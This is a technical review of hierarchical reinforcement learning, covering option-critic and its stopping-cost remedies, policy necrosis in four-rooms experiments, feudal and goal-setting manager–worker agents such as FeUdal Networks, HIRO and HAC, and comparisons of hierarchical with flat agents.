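These scores come from a version that counts only the immediate penalty for stopping. A version that also counted future penalties was more erratic. Its Hero score was 0 at a penalty of 0.005 and 13,835 at 0.01, and its Asterix score rose from 700 at 0.01 to 8,700 at 0.025. Small differences between penalties may not mean much. The right penalty depends on the game, because a penalty of 0.02 has little effect where options differ in value by hundreds of points.

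If two options are exact copies, A is zero and the cost always makes continuing the better choice, so a single option can run for the whole episode. *The Termination Critic* reports this kind of outcome in a visual version of the four rooms, where β tended to settle at a constant 0 or a constant 1 even with a deliberation cost. The cost had moved some options from ending at every step to never ending, and neither behaviour is useful.

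Ammoura and colleagues tried to avoid this by letting the cost vary with the state. Their cost approximates the amount by which the running option beats its best rival, and it is zero if the rival is at least as good. An option worth 5 with a rival worth 4 would cost 1 to stop, and the weaker option would cost nothing. This supplies the push to continue that plain option-critic lacks. They compared it with two fixed costs and with a 2025 method whose penalty shrinks as an option gets longer:

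| Method | Steps to goal | Steps per option | Changes of option per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| Fixed cost, 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| Fixed cost, 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Duration-based cost | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Value-gap cost | 19.1 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The method with by far the longest options took the longest paths. The value-gap cost gave the shortest paths, but its options still lasted only three steps. Each method was trained ten times, and the results varied a lot between runs. The comparison also did not include an agent forced to end its option at every step, so it cannot show whether options lasting more than one step shortened the paths or the cost changed what the agent learned. Ammoura and colleagues say that these results do not show that the options are specialised.

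They also tested adaptation in the ball-and-obstacle task by moving the goal after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, the agent with the value-gap cost reached the new goal 52% of the time, compared with 18% for the agent with a fixed cost and 15% for the agent with a duration-based cost. The agent with the value-gap cost may have reused what its options had learned, but it could equally have relearned faster.

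Their paper contains a short argument that matters more for emergence than any of these scores. If the agent could adjust the cost to maximise its return after costs, it would learn a cost of zero, because with behaviour held fixed, every charge lowers that total. The pressure to stay with an option therefore has to come from something other than the return, so Ammoura and colleagues train the cost on a separate target.

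#### The same pattern inside a language model

A language model built as a *mixture of experts* contains many small networks called experts and a router that activates a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The router resembles a controller, and it receives no penalty for switching experts. In *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Shen and Henderson (2026) measured three such models and found that the set of active experts changed at 94% to 100% of tokens. Switching this often is inefficient when the experts do not all fit in a processor's memory.

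One experiment applied option-critic with a deliberation cost to gpt-oss-20b. Each option is a set of experts that the router may use, and a small controller in each layer learns when to replace the set. The reward favours staying close to the original model. Switching fell from over 50% of tokens to below 5%, while the model kept up to 90% of its original accuracy on three benchmarks. The router can change experts within the permitted set without triggering a switch, so the starting rate is lower than it would be if every change of experts counted.

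This is only a partial parallel, since the original routers did not learn from the return of a reinforcement-learning task. But it shows again that a learned controller need not make lasting choices, and that penalizing switching can produce them with some loss of performance.

### Training stopping and starting separately

The stopping rule in *The Termination Critic* learns to make an option's ending predictable instead of learning from the reward. It does so by lowering the *entropy* of the option's final state, a measure of unpredictability:

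H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that the option ends in state x. An option that always ends at the east doorway has an entropy of 0, and one that ends equally often at each of four doorways has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The calculation pools the endings from all the states where the option starts. An option that stops immediately ends wherever it started, so its end states are as spread out as its start states, and the objective discourages this.

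The objective does not specify which state an option should end in. In a small test environment, training tended to settle on the state that the agent reached most often. In the four-rooms grid, training produced options that usually stopped in a few small regions, and the agent learned faster than option-critic with a deliberation cost. The learned options were also tested with a planner that had to reach goals anywhere in the grid. Options from the deliberation-cost agent were hardly better than basic moves, while those from the termination critic performed about as well as good options aimed at random locations.

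The separate stopping objective and the variety in the task both helped here. The goal switched among eight locations every 20 episodes, and only the controller could observe where it was, which encouraged the options to learn behavior useful for several goals.

*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) addresses where options start by giving each option an *interest function*, a positive number for each state that multiplies the probability that the controller picks the option there. Suppose a controller chooses evenly among four options, and their interests in some state are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. After rescaling, the first option has a probability of 0.75 and the others about 0.08 each. The agent learns the interest functions from the task reward, so this remedy adds a part to the agent but no new reward.

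Across 70 runs in the four rooms, the agent with interest functions needed roughly 100 fewer steps than plain option-critic. Its options specialised in different regions, and their stopping rules came to match those regions, whereas the plain agent's options stopped everywhere. However, both agents had a fixed controller that chose evenly among the options. This favoured the agent with interest functions, because it could learn to override those choices and the plain agent could not.

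Later experiments in the same paper trained the controller too. In a T-shaped maze with two goals, the agent with interest functions learned about twice as fast as plain option-critic, and its performance fell less when the researchers removed the goal it visited most. This is better evidence, though the agent had only two options. A freely adjustable controller could represent the same choices without interest functions, so they must help here by changing how the agent learns rather than by making new behaviour possible.

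Kamat and Precup aimed at the dominance of a single option. Their diversity bonus turned out not to be enough. On the two-legged walker, an agent with the bonus but the original stopping rule still let one option take over, and its performance dropped. They therefore added a second aid, a stopping rule that depends on how much the options differ. For each state the agent computes

D = (difference between options − average difference) / standard deviation

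and raises β where D is positive and lowers it where D is negative. If the average difference is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.2, a doorway where the options differ by 0.9 has a D of 2, and a spot where they differ by 0.3 has a D of −1. Since D averages zero over the agent's recent experience, it cannot push β up everywhere.

With both aids, the two options stayed active and the robots did better than with plain option-critic. Some of the ways the options split a task were easy to understand. In a task where the agent has to find a red box in a room, one option turned on the spot to look for the box and the other moved towards it. A one-legged hopping robot tended to switch options just before landing. Learning was slower at the start because the agent had to train two useful options instead of one, and adding more options slowed it further.

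These remedies show that agents can learn lasting or specialised options, but the result depends heavily on the remedy. A penalty for switching options makes them last longer but does not ensure that they differ. A diversity bonus does not change the stopping rule, which can still favour one option.

### What the extra options contribute

It is odd that adding more options helps so much if they last only a step or two. Liu and Jing tried to explain this with a much larger experiment than the earlier ones. They trained 350 copies of each four-rooms agent for 1,000 episodes, each copy from a different random seed. They used five versions of the task, which differed in how often moves went wrong, and two kinds of reward. One was the original reward of 1 at the goal, and the other was a reward of −1 for every step.

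Learning curves reflect both how much an agent has learned and how much it is still exploring. To remove the effect of exploration, Liu and Jing saved the trained policies, turned off random moves and calculated the exact expected number of steps to the goal from every starting cell, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The only remaining variation came from training.

#### Lasting options were not the reason

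The earlier comparison with forced stopping comes from these tests. With the per-step penalty, having eight options instead of one cut the number of steps needed to about an eighth, whether or not the options were forced to stop. For every number of options, the difference between the agents with and without forced stopping was small enough to be chance. The probability of reaching the goal within the limit also rose from about 4% to 96% for both agents.

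With the original reward, the stopping rule had some effect over the last 100 training episodes. With two options, agents that learned when to stop needed 12% to 24% fewer steps than agents that always stopped. With four options the two performed about the same, and with eight the learned rule was worse by 11% to 37%. This agrees with the theoretical argument that a learned stopping rule can block useful exploration, which matters more when there are more options to explore. The results do not fit the idea that more options help because they last for multiple steps.

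Liu and Jing trained neural-network agents in two continuous versions of the same floor plan, with inconclusive results. With eight options, learned stopping appeared to reduce the number of steps by 29% in one version and increase it by 16% in the other, but the uncertainty was so large that the true effect could have been a reduction or an increase in both.

#### Policies that stop learning

Extra options helped because of how each option chose its actions. Option-critic converts action preferences into probabilities with a *softmax*, whose temperature determines how strongly the highest preference dominates. The original four-rooms agent used a temperature of 0.001, which makes its choices nearly deterministic when preferences differ even slightly.

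Suppose an option starts with a probability of 1/4 for each move, and the agent estimates that the move it has just tried is better than average by 0.008. With a learning rate of 0.25, the update puts that move's preference ahead of the others by 0.002. Divided by the temperature, this becomes 2, and the move's probability jumps to

e² / (e² + 3) ≈ 0.71

If the estimated advantage had been 0.032, the probability would have been above 0.999. Early estimates are mostly guesswork, so the favoured move may well be wrong. But the option now almost never tries another move in that cell, and further updates to the chosen move are close to zero, so the option keeps choosing it even if it is wrong.

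Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. An option is necrotic in a cell if it has settled on a suboptimal move there. With the per-step penalty, a typical option was necrotic in about three fifths of the cells.

They tested the explanation by trying to reverse the damage. After 500 episodes of training with the original reward, they copied each agent exactly. One copy continued as before, and the other made a random move 10% of the time. Both then took the same test without random moves. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal over the five versions of the task:

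| Number of options | No random moves in training | Random moves after episode 500 | Runs improved, out of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 350 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 344 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 211 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 138 |

A single option with some exploration did as well as eight without it. The single-option agents that explored also recovered quickly, halving their expected number of steps within ten episodes of the split. With a penalty per step and random moves throughout training, a single option that stopped at every step needed 36.5 steps, while eight options needed 85.0. Once the options could learn properly, having more of them made performance worse, partly because eight options have to share the same 1,000 episodes of practice.

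#### Spare policies

Adding options without exploration did not make the individual options any better. In the version of the task where half of all moves could send the robot to a random cell, a typical option was stuck on a wrong move in 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. What fell was the chance that all the options were stuck in the same cell:

| Number of options | All options stuck | Controller picks a stuck option although a usable one exists | Expected steps |
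|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 220.5 |

When one option is stuck, another often works. All eight would be stuck in only 1.5% of cells if their failures were completely independent, and in 59% if they all failed in the same places. The measured figure is 3.9%, which is what about six independent options would produce. With the original reward, eight options were equivalent to about four independent ones.

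The controller made poor use of these spare options. With eight options, it picked a usable one in only about 53% of cells, up from 41% with a single option, yet the expected number of steps fell by more than three quarters. The test may account for some of this gap, because it turned off random moves but kept the controller's 10% random choices of option. In a cell where the option the controller prefers is stuck, a random choice can get the robot moving again if another option is usable there. An agent with a single option has no other option to switch to.

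These options differ mainly because each got stuck in different places. The results don't suggest that one learned to reach the east doorway and another the south. A score that rises with more options can come from a collection of faulty policies with different faults, so it isn't necessarily a sign of hierarchy.

#### How far the result extends

The detailed evidence comes from one small gridworld in which a single policy can already solve the task, so it cannot show that lasting options would be useless in a harder environment. The test for necrosis also requires knowing which moves are optimal, which is rarely possible in larger problems.

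The extreme softmax setting is a narrower concern, because the failure to explore is not limited to nearly deterministic policies. In one of the continuous versions, Liu and Jing used a temperature of 0.5, five hundred times the extreme setting. An agent with one option and no added exploration still averaged 970 steps, close to the limit. Making a random move half of the time reduced the average to 250, and rewarding randomness reduced it to 156. These agents always stopped their options at every step, so the results are not evidence about learned stopping.

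Liu and Jing did not test a deliberation cost or a predictability objective as a remedy for option collapse, and they list both for future work. Either might produce lasting options that help even when the underlying policies explore well.

The faster recovery that Bacon and colleagues reported in 2016 needs a similar check. Their flat agents used the same temperature of 0.001, so when the goal moved, they may have been stuck in many cells with no other policies to switch to. Liu and Jing did not move the goal, so their experiments do not show how much of that recovery came from reusable skills.

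## Experiments with managers that set goals for workers

Option-critic's options learn only from the task reward. In manager-and-worker agents, the worker earns a separate reward for reaching the manager's goals, so it can learn before the agent has ever solved the task. But this subgoal reward helps the worker a lot, so most of these experiments show how agents learn to use goals, and few test whether goals would develop without it.

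### Orders in a maze

Dayan and Hinton tried the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they divided into four blocks, each block into four smaller ones, and so on. Every block had a manager. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west into the next block, or to search for the goal inside the current block. Only the lowest level moved the agent.

The design has two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a lower level is rewarded for going east as ordered even if the goal lies to the west, so it can learn to travel between blocks before the agent has found the goal. Under *information hiding*, each level receives the agent's position only at its own scale and does not receive the orders from two levels up. A manager also updates its estimates only when every level below did as ordered, because otherwise it would attribute the results of other actions to its order.

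The feudal agent started more slowly than a flat Q-learning agent because it wasted many early moves on orders that its lower levels could not yet carry out. It then learned the route much faster, and the same happened after the goal moved. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune the learning settings. The agent also learned reusable skills that its current goal did not require, such as crossing from one quarter of the maze to another.

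The drawback of these skills is that each level must learn to carry out every order, including useless ones. The blocks can also lead the agent to make worse moves, such as going north from one square when south would have been better. The experimenters drew the blocks, wrote the orders and defined what counted as carrying them out, so the agent only had to learn which order to give and how to follow it.

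### Objects as goals

Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016) applied the idea of a goal-setting manager to neural networks with a system called h-DQN, described in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key worth 100 points, then open a door worth 300. Random exploration almost never gets that far, and DQN, which has no hierarchy, scored 0.

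The experimenters built an object detector for the game that proposes objects such as ladders, doors and the key. The manager picks one as the goal, and the worker earns a reward if the player reaches it. The goal stays the same until the player reaches it or the episode ends. For the first 2.3 million steps, the manager picked at random while the worker practised. The two then trained together for another 2 million steps. By the end, the agent scored about 400 points per episode, and its manager had learned to pick the key more often. This is good evidence that a manager can learn which goals to choose from a list it is given.

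### Directions in a learned space

*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list with goals that the agent invents. The manager learns to convert the screen into a vector of numbers that describes the state. Each goal is a direction in which this vector should change. The same goal can be useful in many situations, for example to make the agent swim up for air from anywhere in the sea.

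At each step the agent adds up its most recent goals and compresses the sum into 16 numbers. The worker produces 16 numbers for each possible action, and the better an action's numbers match the goal's, the more likely the agent is to take it. The compression has no constant term, so the worker cannot learn to replace the manager's signal with a fixed vector. This guarantees that the goal influences behaviour, even if the goal is meaningless.

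The manager works on a slower time scale than the worker. Each goal concerns the change over the next ten steps, and the manager's memory has ten groups of units that take turns updating, so each group changes only once every ten steps. The manager still issues a new goal at every step. The agent sums recent goals, so its instructions to the worker change gradually, but it never commits to one goal for a fixed period.

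#### How the two parts learn

The manager's training rule compares its goal with what happened next. If gₜ is the goal and sₜ the manager's description of the state at step t, the update follows

Aₜ × the gradient of cos(sₜ₊₁₀ − sₜ, gₜ)

Here Aₜ is the return minus the return the manager predicted. The cosine measures how closely two directions match, from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite ones. The update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state moved when the return is higher than predicted, and away from it when the return is lower. The rule treats the state descriptions as fixed, because the manager could otherwise improve the match by changing its description of the state instead of its goal. It also assumes that the worker roughly follows the goals.

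The worker's extra reward measures how well recent movement matches the goals:

rₜ = (1/c) × Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i from 1 to c

The paper sets c to 10. For a smaller example, let c be 2 and let the state have two coordinates. Suppose the state moves from (0, 0) to (0, 4) and then to (3, 4), and both goals point along (1, 0). The last step moved the state by (3, 0), which is in the direction of its goal, so the cosine is 1. The two steps together moved it by (3, 4), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the earlier goal. The reward is the average of the two cosines, (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. The worker maximises the task return plus α times the return from these goal rewards, so with α = 0.5 this step adds 0.4 to the task reward. Dayan and Hinton's workers, by contrast, did not receive the task reward.

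#### What the agent learned

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent solved the first room within 200 million steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. A flat agent with a memory of similar size needed more than 300 million steps to reach 400 points and stayed there until about 900 million. Two of the places the manager's goals pointed to were roughly the ladder and the key that Kulkarni and colleagues had supplied by hand. The hierarchical agent also did better on several other games, including by a factor of seven on Frostbite, but the flat agent did better on Alien, Seaquest and Breakout. These curves average the best five of 100 runs with different settings, so they show the performance of well-tuned agents rather than typical ones.

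In a separate test on Seaquest, the researchers checked whether the manager's choice of goal matters. They gave the worker one goal that the manager had produced during play and kept it fixed for a whole episode. Different goals sent the submarine to different parts of the screen, and one made it rise for air.

There is also some evidence that earlier training can be reused. Atari agents usually repeat each action four times. The researchers took a hierarchical agent trained this way, made its time scales four times longer and continued training without the repeats. It learned faster than new agents on every game they tried, whereas earlier training helped the flat agent only on Ms. Pacman. All the weights kept training, so the benefit could come from any part of the network.

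#### Taking the aids away

The most informative experiments remove one part of the design at a time. The paper presents them as learning curves:

| Variant | What changed | Result compared with the full agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-feudal | Manager learns only from gradients passed back by the worker, with no goal reward | Much worse |
| Ordinary manager training | A standard policy-gradient rule replaces the rule based on observed movement | Much worse |
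| Absolute goals | Goals name a target state instead of a direction | Much worse |
| Goal reward only | Worker no longer receives the task reward | Worse, but better than the three above |
| One-step horizon | Goals concern only the next step | Worse, but with a smaller loss than those above |
| Ordinary memory | Manager's memory updates fully at every step | Failed badly |

The non-feudal variant is the closest of these experiments to testing whether hierarchy develops on its own. It has the same network as the full agent, including the channel for goals and the slow memory, but the manager and worker both learn from the task reward alone. It learned something, but much less than the full agent, so the goal channel alone was not enough to match the full agent's performance.

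This comparison changes both the manager's training rule and the worker's reward. A further experiment varied only α, the weight on the goal reward. Agents with a larger α clearly scored higher on Gravitar and Amidar, while on other games the best α could be well below 1. The goal reward therefore helps on at least some games, but the manager's training probably explains part of the non-feudal variant's lower performance.

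Lower scores also don't confirm the paper's prediction that goals trained this way would be meaningless. A network could still develop a stable code for different behaviours. Holding its goals constant, as in the Seaquest test, would show whether it had.

Cutting the manager's horizon from ten steps to one was one of the least damaging changes, though it should have been one of the most damaging if the manager helped mainly by planning over long stretches. This suggests that much of the benefit came from training the manager and worker on different signals.

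### Goals as changes in position

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes HIRO, a system that drops the learned goal space. HIRO controls a simulated four-legged robot, or "ant", and its manager sets goals as changes in the robot's position and the positions of its limbs. The manager chooses a new goal every c steps. Between choices, a fixed formula subtracts the movement so far from the goal, so that the target stays in the same place.

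The worker's reward is minus the distance between the target and the robot's next state:

r = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

If only the robot's position on the floor counts, and it starts at (0, 0) with a goal of changing that position by (3, 4), standing still gives a reward of −5. Moving to (0, 1) leaves a change of (3, 3) and gives a reward of about −4.24. The worker receives this reward from the first step, whether or not the manager's goals are sensible.

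The experimenters chose a general goal space but still restricted it. Goals specified positions but not speeds, and the manager could set goals of at most 10 units of horizontal movement in each direction and half a unit of height. In the navigation tasks, the manager's reward at every step was the negative of the distance to the final target, which is far more informative than the rare points in Montezuma's Revenge.

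Nachum and colleagues also built three features of FeUdal Networks into HIRO, separately and together. The first column below gives apples collected minus bombs touched. The others give success rates for walking round a U-shaped maze, pushing a block out of the way, and pushing a block into a gap to use as a bridge:

| Version | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
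| Goals in a learned space | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Manager trained as in FeUdal Networks | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| Reward for direction only | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With a learned goal space, the agent hardly learned at all. This is probably because the worker's reward is not very meaningful until the goal space has been learned, while raw positions are useful as goals immediately. The result is not a fair test of FeUdal Networks as a whole, since the official code was unavailable and the robot's state, unlike an Atari screen, already lists the positions that matter.

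"Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" also tested several forms of option-critic on these tasks, and none performed reasonably well. The paper attributes this mainly to the lack of a separate reward for the lower level, without which it is hard to learn to walk. A flat agent also made almost no progress, but that alone does not show that hierarchy caused HIRO's advantage.

### A worker that keeps changing

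When both levels learn together, the same goal leads to different results at different times. Suppose that early in training the manager sets a goal of five units east, and the worker, which cannot walk yet, ends up one unit north. The agent stores this experience and reuses it later in training. By then the worker may go east reliably, so the manager learns from a result that the goal no longer produces. *Theoretical Remarks on Feudal Hierarchies* (Carvalho, Melo and Santos) describes the two levels as separate decision processes, with the upper one depending on the lower one's current policy.

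HIRO's remedy is to relabel the record with a goal for which the current worker would have taken the same actions. It considers ten candidates: the original goal, the change that really happened and eight random variations on that change. It scores each candidate as

−½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, gᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is a recorded action and μ(sᵢ, gᵢ) is what the current worker would do under the candidate goal. If the recorded actions were 0.2 and 0.4, and the worker would now output 0.9 and 0.8 for the eastward goal but 0.3 and 0.4 for a northward one, the scores are −0.325 and −0.005. The record then counts as an experience of asking for north.

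Without relabelling, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with movable blocks. Another way to avoid the problem is to train the worker first and then freeze it. This helped in the apple-gathering task, where the robot needs similar movements throughout. It hurt in the harder navigation tasks, because the worker could not adapt to situations that came up only later.

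#### Pretending that the worker is perfect

*Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) presents hierarchical actor-critic (HAC), which trains each level as if the levels below it had already finished learning. If the manager sets state A as the goal and the worker ends up in state B, HAC stores an experience in which the manager set B as the goal and the worker reached it. The manager receives a reward of −1 for each choice that does not reach the final goal and 0 for one that does, whatever route the worker took.

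A manager that trains only on these records has no examples of failed goals, so it may start setting goals far beyond the worker's reach. HAC therefore tests some of the manager's goals. In a test, the worker tries to reach the goal without exploratory noise, and if it misses within H attempts, the manager receives a penalty of −H. The agent performed significantly worse without these tests. The user sets H and the number of levels. Levy and colleagues trained hierarchies with up to three levels.

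HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of how each method handles the changing worker, because HAC also relabels the final goals in its records so that some attempts count as successes, and HIRO does not. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods' relabelling on a U-shaped ant maze and found that HIRO's performed better.

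Both remedies have limitations. *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026) points out that HAC's correction works only if the manager's reward does not depend on the worker's route, which would rule out a task with apples and bombs along the way. HIRO can handle such rewards, but the manager can no longer learn from a relabelled record about the goal it originally chose. The worker's learning problem also keeps changing, because the manager changes which goals it sets. *S3* (2026) argues that hindsight methods address only the effects of this mutual dependence.

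### Learned goal spaces since HIRO

Later systems have made learned goals work by giving the goal space its own training objective. The agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) learns a model of its environment from images. A second network compresses the model's states into discrete codes, and the manager picks one as a goal at fixed intervals. The manager receives rewards for exploration as well as for the task.

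The objective used to learn the goal space strongly affects how often the worker succeeds. Suppose one doorway is five steps east and another is five steps west. A goal space learned from distances or values may give them the same code because they are equally far away, even though the worker has to walk in opposite directions to reach them. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) found that the worker succeeded much less often with a goal space learned from values than with one learned from actions.

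In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues, 2026), both levels shape the goals. The worker's action-value estimates separate targets that need different actions, while the manager's estimates encourage merging targets that serve the same purpose. The resulting goals form meaningful clusters, though the agent learns them from a fixed set of recorded behaviour. The researchers fix the length of each option during training, partly to prevent option collapse, but after training the manager chooses again at every step.

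### Choosing goals and having goals

The main methods leave different amounts for training to decide:

| Method | Goal space | When the goal can change | Worker's reward | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feudal maze agent | Hand-drawn blocks | When the agent enters another block at that scale | Carrying out the order | Which order to give and how to follow it |
| h-DQN | Objects from a hand-built detector | When the player reaches the object or the episode ends | Reaching the object | Which object to pick and how to reach it |
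| FeUdal Networks | Directions in a learned space | Every step, with a ten-step horizon | Task reward plus movement in the right direction | The space, which direction to choose and how to follow it |
| HIRO | Changes in position | Every c steps | Closeness to the target | Which change to ask for and how to produce it |
| HAC | States of the environment | On success or after H attempts | Reaching the target quickly | Which states to aim for and how to reach them |

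Managers learn to choose goals. The manager in h-DQN came to choose the key more often, and the one in FeUdal Networks found similar landmarks without being given a list of them. Workers also learn what the goals mean. Dayan and Hinton note that an order need not mean anything to a lower level at first, and that its meaning is the effect it comes to have on that level's choices.

But in every method in the table, the designer built in a reward for the worker to follow the manager and set the time scale or the rule for ending a goal, so the agents did not have to discover that setting goals is worthwhile. Only the non-feudal variant of FeUdal Networks had to, and its poor scores are the best evidence from this family that task reward alone is a weak source of goals.

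## Comparisons of hierarchical and flat agents

One way to test whether a hierarchy helps an agent earn more reward is to compare an agent with a built-in hierarchy to a flat agent on the same task. But the two agents usually differ in several ways at once, so a comparison is useful only if it separates those differences.

### Replay and exploration in the four rooms

*The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Jong, Hester and Stone, 2008) examined agents that find subgoals partway through training and turn them into options. These agents usually learn the option policies through *experience replay*, in which they store their past steps and run the update rule over them again. So besides having options, such an agent has learned more from its old data than an ordinary Q-learning agent has.

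To separate the two effects, they trained three agents in the four-rooms grid with plain Q-learning for 20 episodes. The first agent then received the doorways as subgoals and learned an option for each by replaying stored experience. The second replayed its stored experience with the same number of updates but created no options. The third continued with plain Q-learning. Averaged over 50 runs, the first two agents improved equally and both beat the third, so the options added no benefit beyond that of replay.

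An agent given four perfect doorway options from the start learned more slowly than an agent with none. Until the agent finds the goal, it chooses at random, and every option takes it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. It therefore needs at least five basic moves in a row to get from a doorway to the goal. If it picks evenly among four moves and four options, it makes five basic moves in a row only once in 32 attempts, and few of those sequences end at the goal. The same options helped when the experimenters withheld them for the first 20 episodes or made them unavailable in the room with the goal.

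The options no longer made a difference when the agents explored thoroughly. In this test, every choice started with a high estimated value, so the agents kept trying all of them until experience lowered the estimates. Even an option that led straight to the goal did not speed up learning, because the agent still had to try the alternatives often enough to learn that they were no better.

Removing choices did help. One agent was limited to options outside the goal's room and to basic moves inside it, and it learned very quickly because it never had to explore most of the other three rooms. However, the experimenters already knew which moves it could do without. An agent that had to find this out would first have to explore those rooms, losing the time it would have saved. Jong and colleagues suggest that a useful option must therefore carry over something from earlier experience, such as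 the habit of walking straight through empty rooms.

An older paper, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, reported a similar result. Agents with a hand-written tree of subtasks did better than flat Q-learning at first. But flat Q-learning overtook the version whose subtasks could not ignore irrelevant details of the state, because that version had too many values to learn.

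### Four explanations for an advantage on robot tasks

By 2019 the gap between the two kinds of agent looked much larger, because hierarchical agents could solve simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to find out why in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They used four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot called the "ant". It walks round a U-shaped corridor in AntMaze, pushes a block aside to reach its target in AntPush, and pushes a small block to a target in AntBlock and AntBlockMaze. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, with five random seeds. The best hierarchical agent was HIRO, whose manager gives the worker a new target position every ten steps.

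The researchers collected four explanations for its advantage, which combine two features of a manager's choices with two stages at which they could help:

| Feature of the manager's choices | Possible benefit in training | Possible benefit in exploration |
|---|---|---|
| They last many steps | Rewards pass back through fewer decisions | The robot keeps going in one direction and gets further |
| They have a meaning | The value of "three units east" is easier to learn than the value of a set of joint forces | Random destinations are more useful than random twitches |

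A robot moving at random typically ends farther from its start if it keeps each direction for several steps. If it takes 100 unit steps and chooses left or right at random before each one, it typically ends about 10 units from its start. If it chooses only once every ten steps, the typical distance is 10 × √10, or about 32 units.

#### Two intervals instead of one

HIRO's ten-step interval affects both how the agent gathers experience and how the manager learns from it. Nachum and colleagues separated these into an exploration interval and a training interval. With an exploration interval of 10 and a training interval of 1, for example, the manager still sets a goal every ten steps but learns from what happens over single steps.

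The training interval mattered most in AntMaze and AntPush, where the agent needed an interval above 1 to solve the task adequately. Increasing it further brought no consistent gain. A longer exploration interval tended to help on every task except AntMaze. But even an agent that changed its goal at every step often made real progress, while the flat agents did not. How long the manager keeps each goal therefore explains only part of the performance gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

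#### A flat agent with borrowed experience

A more direct test added a "shadow" agent, a flat agent that trained alongside HIRO. Its training batches contained 70% its own experience and 30% HIRO's. The shadow agent should do well if hierarchy mainly improves exploration, because it could learn from HIRO's exploration, but should fall behind if hierarchy mainly makes learning easier.

The flat agent did about as well as the hierarchical one on every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse, but it needed *multi-step rewards* to do so. With three-step rewards, the best setting here, the agent adds up the next three rewards before it relies on an estimated value, so information about a reward travels back three steps at a time instead of one. This gives the flat agent much of the benefit that the manager gets from learning from ten-step stretches. Multi-step rewards were not enough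 by themselves. A flat agent that had them but gathered all its own experience made almost no progress.

#### Exploring without a manager

Finally, Nachum and colleagues designed two ways for flat agents to find good experience on their own, both with three-step rewards.

*Explore & Exploit* trains two flat policies on shared experience. One maximises the task reward, and the other learns to reach positions that a random process generates. Every few steps the agent randomly picks which policy to follow, choosing the task policy with probability 0.8. The agent keeps HIRO's goal-reaching but has no manager that learns which goals to set.

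*Switching Ensemble* trains five flat policies, all on the task reward, and switches to a randomly chosen one at regular intervals. It has sub-policies but no subgoals or learned controller.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble both roughly matched the hierarchical agents, except that Explore & Exploit fell short on AntBlockMaze and Switching Ensemble on AntPush. The learned controller was therefore not essential on these tasks. Keeping the same policy for several steps was almost always better than drawing again at every step. Switching Ensemble's success also resembles the benefit of spare policies in the four rooms, though the researchers did not measure how its five policies differed.

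Like the hierarchical agents, the flat alternatives used a separate neural network for each policy. An experiment in the appendix merged these into a single network with several outputs. Performance dropped consistently, most of all for HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Some of the apparent benefit of hierarchy may therefore come from keeping two different learning problems in separate networks.

#### What the design leaves open

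Every hierarchical agent in the study made a new high-level choice at fixed intervals, so the results do not show whether an agent gains from learning when to switch. HIRO and the exploring half of Explore & Exploit both relied on goals expressed as horizontal coordinates relative to the robot, which the researchers chose because they suit these tasks. The experiments removed the manager but kept the fixed intervals and, in Explore & Exploit, the reward for reaching meaningful positions, both of which had made HIRO's hierarchy work.

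Nachum and colleagues also note that they did not test transfer to new tasks, and that other designs or tasks with rarer rewards could give different results. It is hard to tell whether sub-policies are reusable when agents are tested on one task at a time.

### When the agent can decline to use its options

Another kind of comparison gives the controller both basic actions and options and records how often it uses each. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Complex 3D Environments* (Avila Pires, Behbahani and colleagues, 2023) did this with an agent called H2O2. Its lower level learns from recordings of the agent's experience, with a reward of 1 for reaching a situation that occurred later in the same recording. The controller learns from the task reward. The researchers trained H2O2 on eight first-person 3D tasks with rare rewards and compared it with a flat agent that used the controller's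 learning algorithm.

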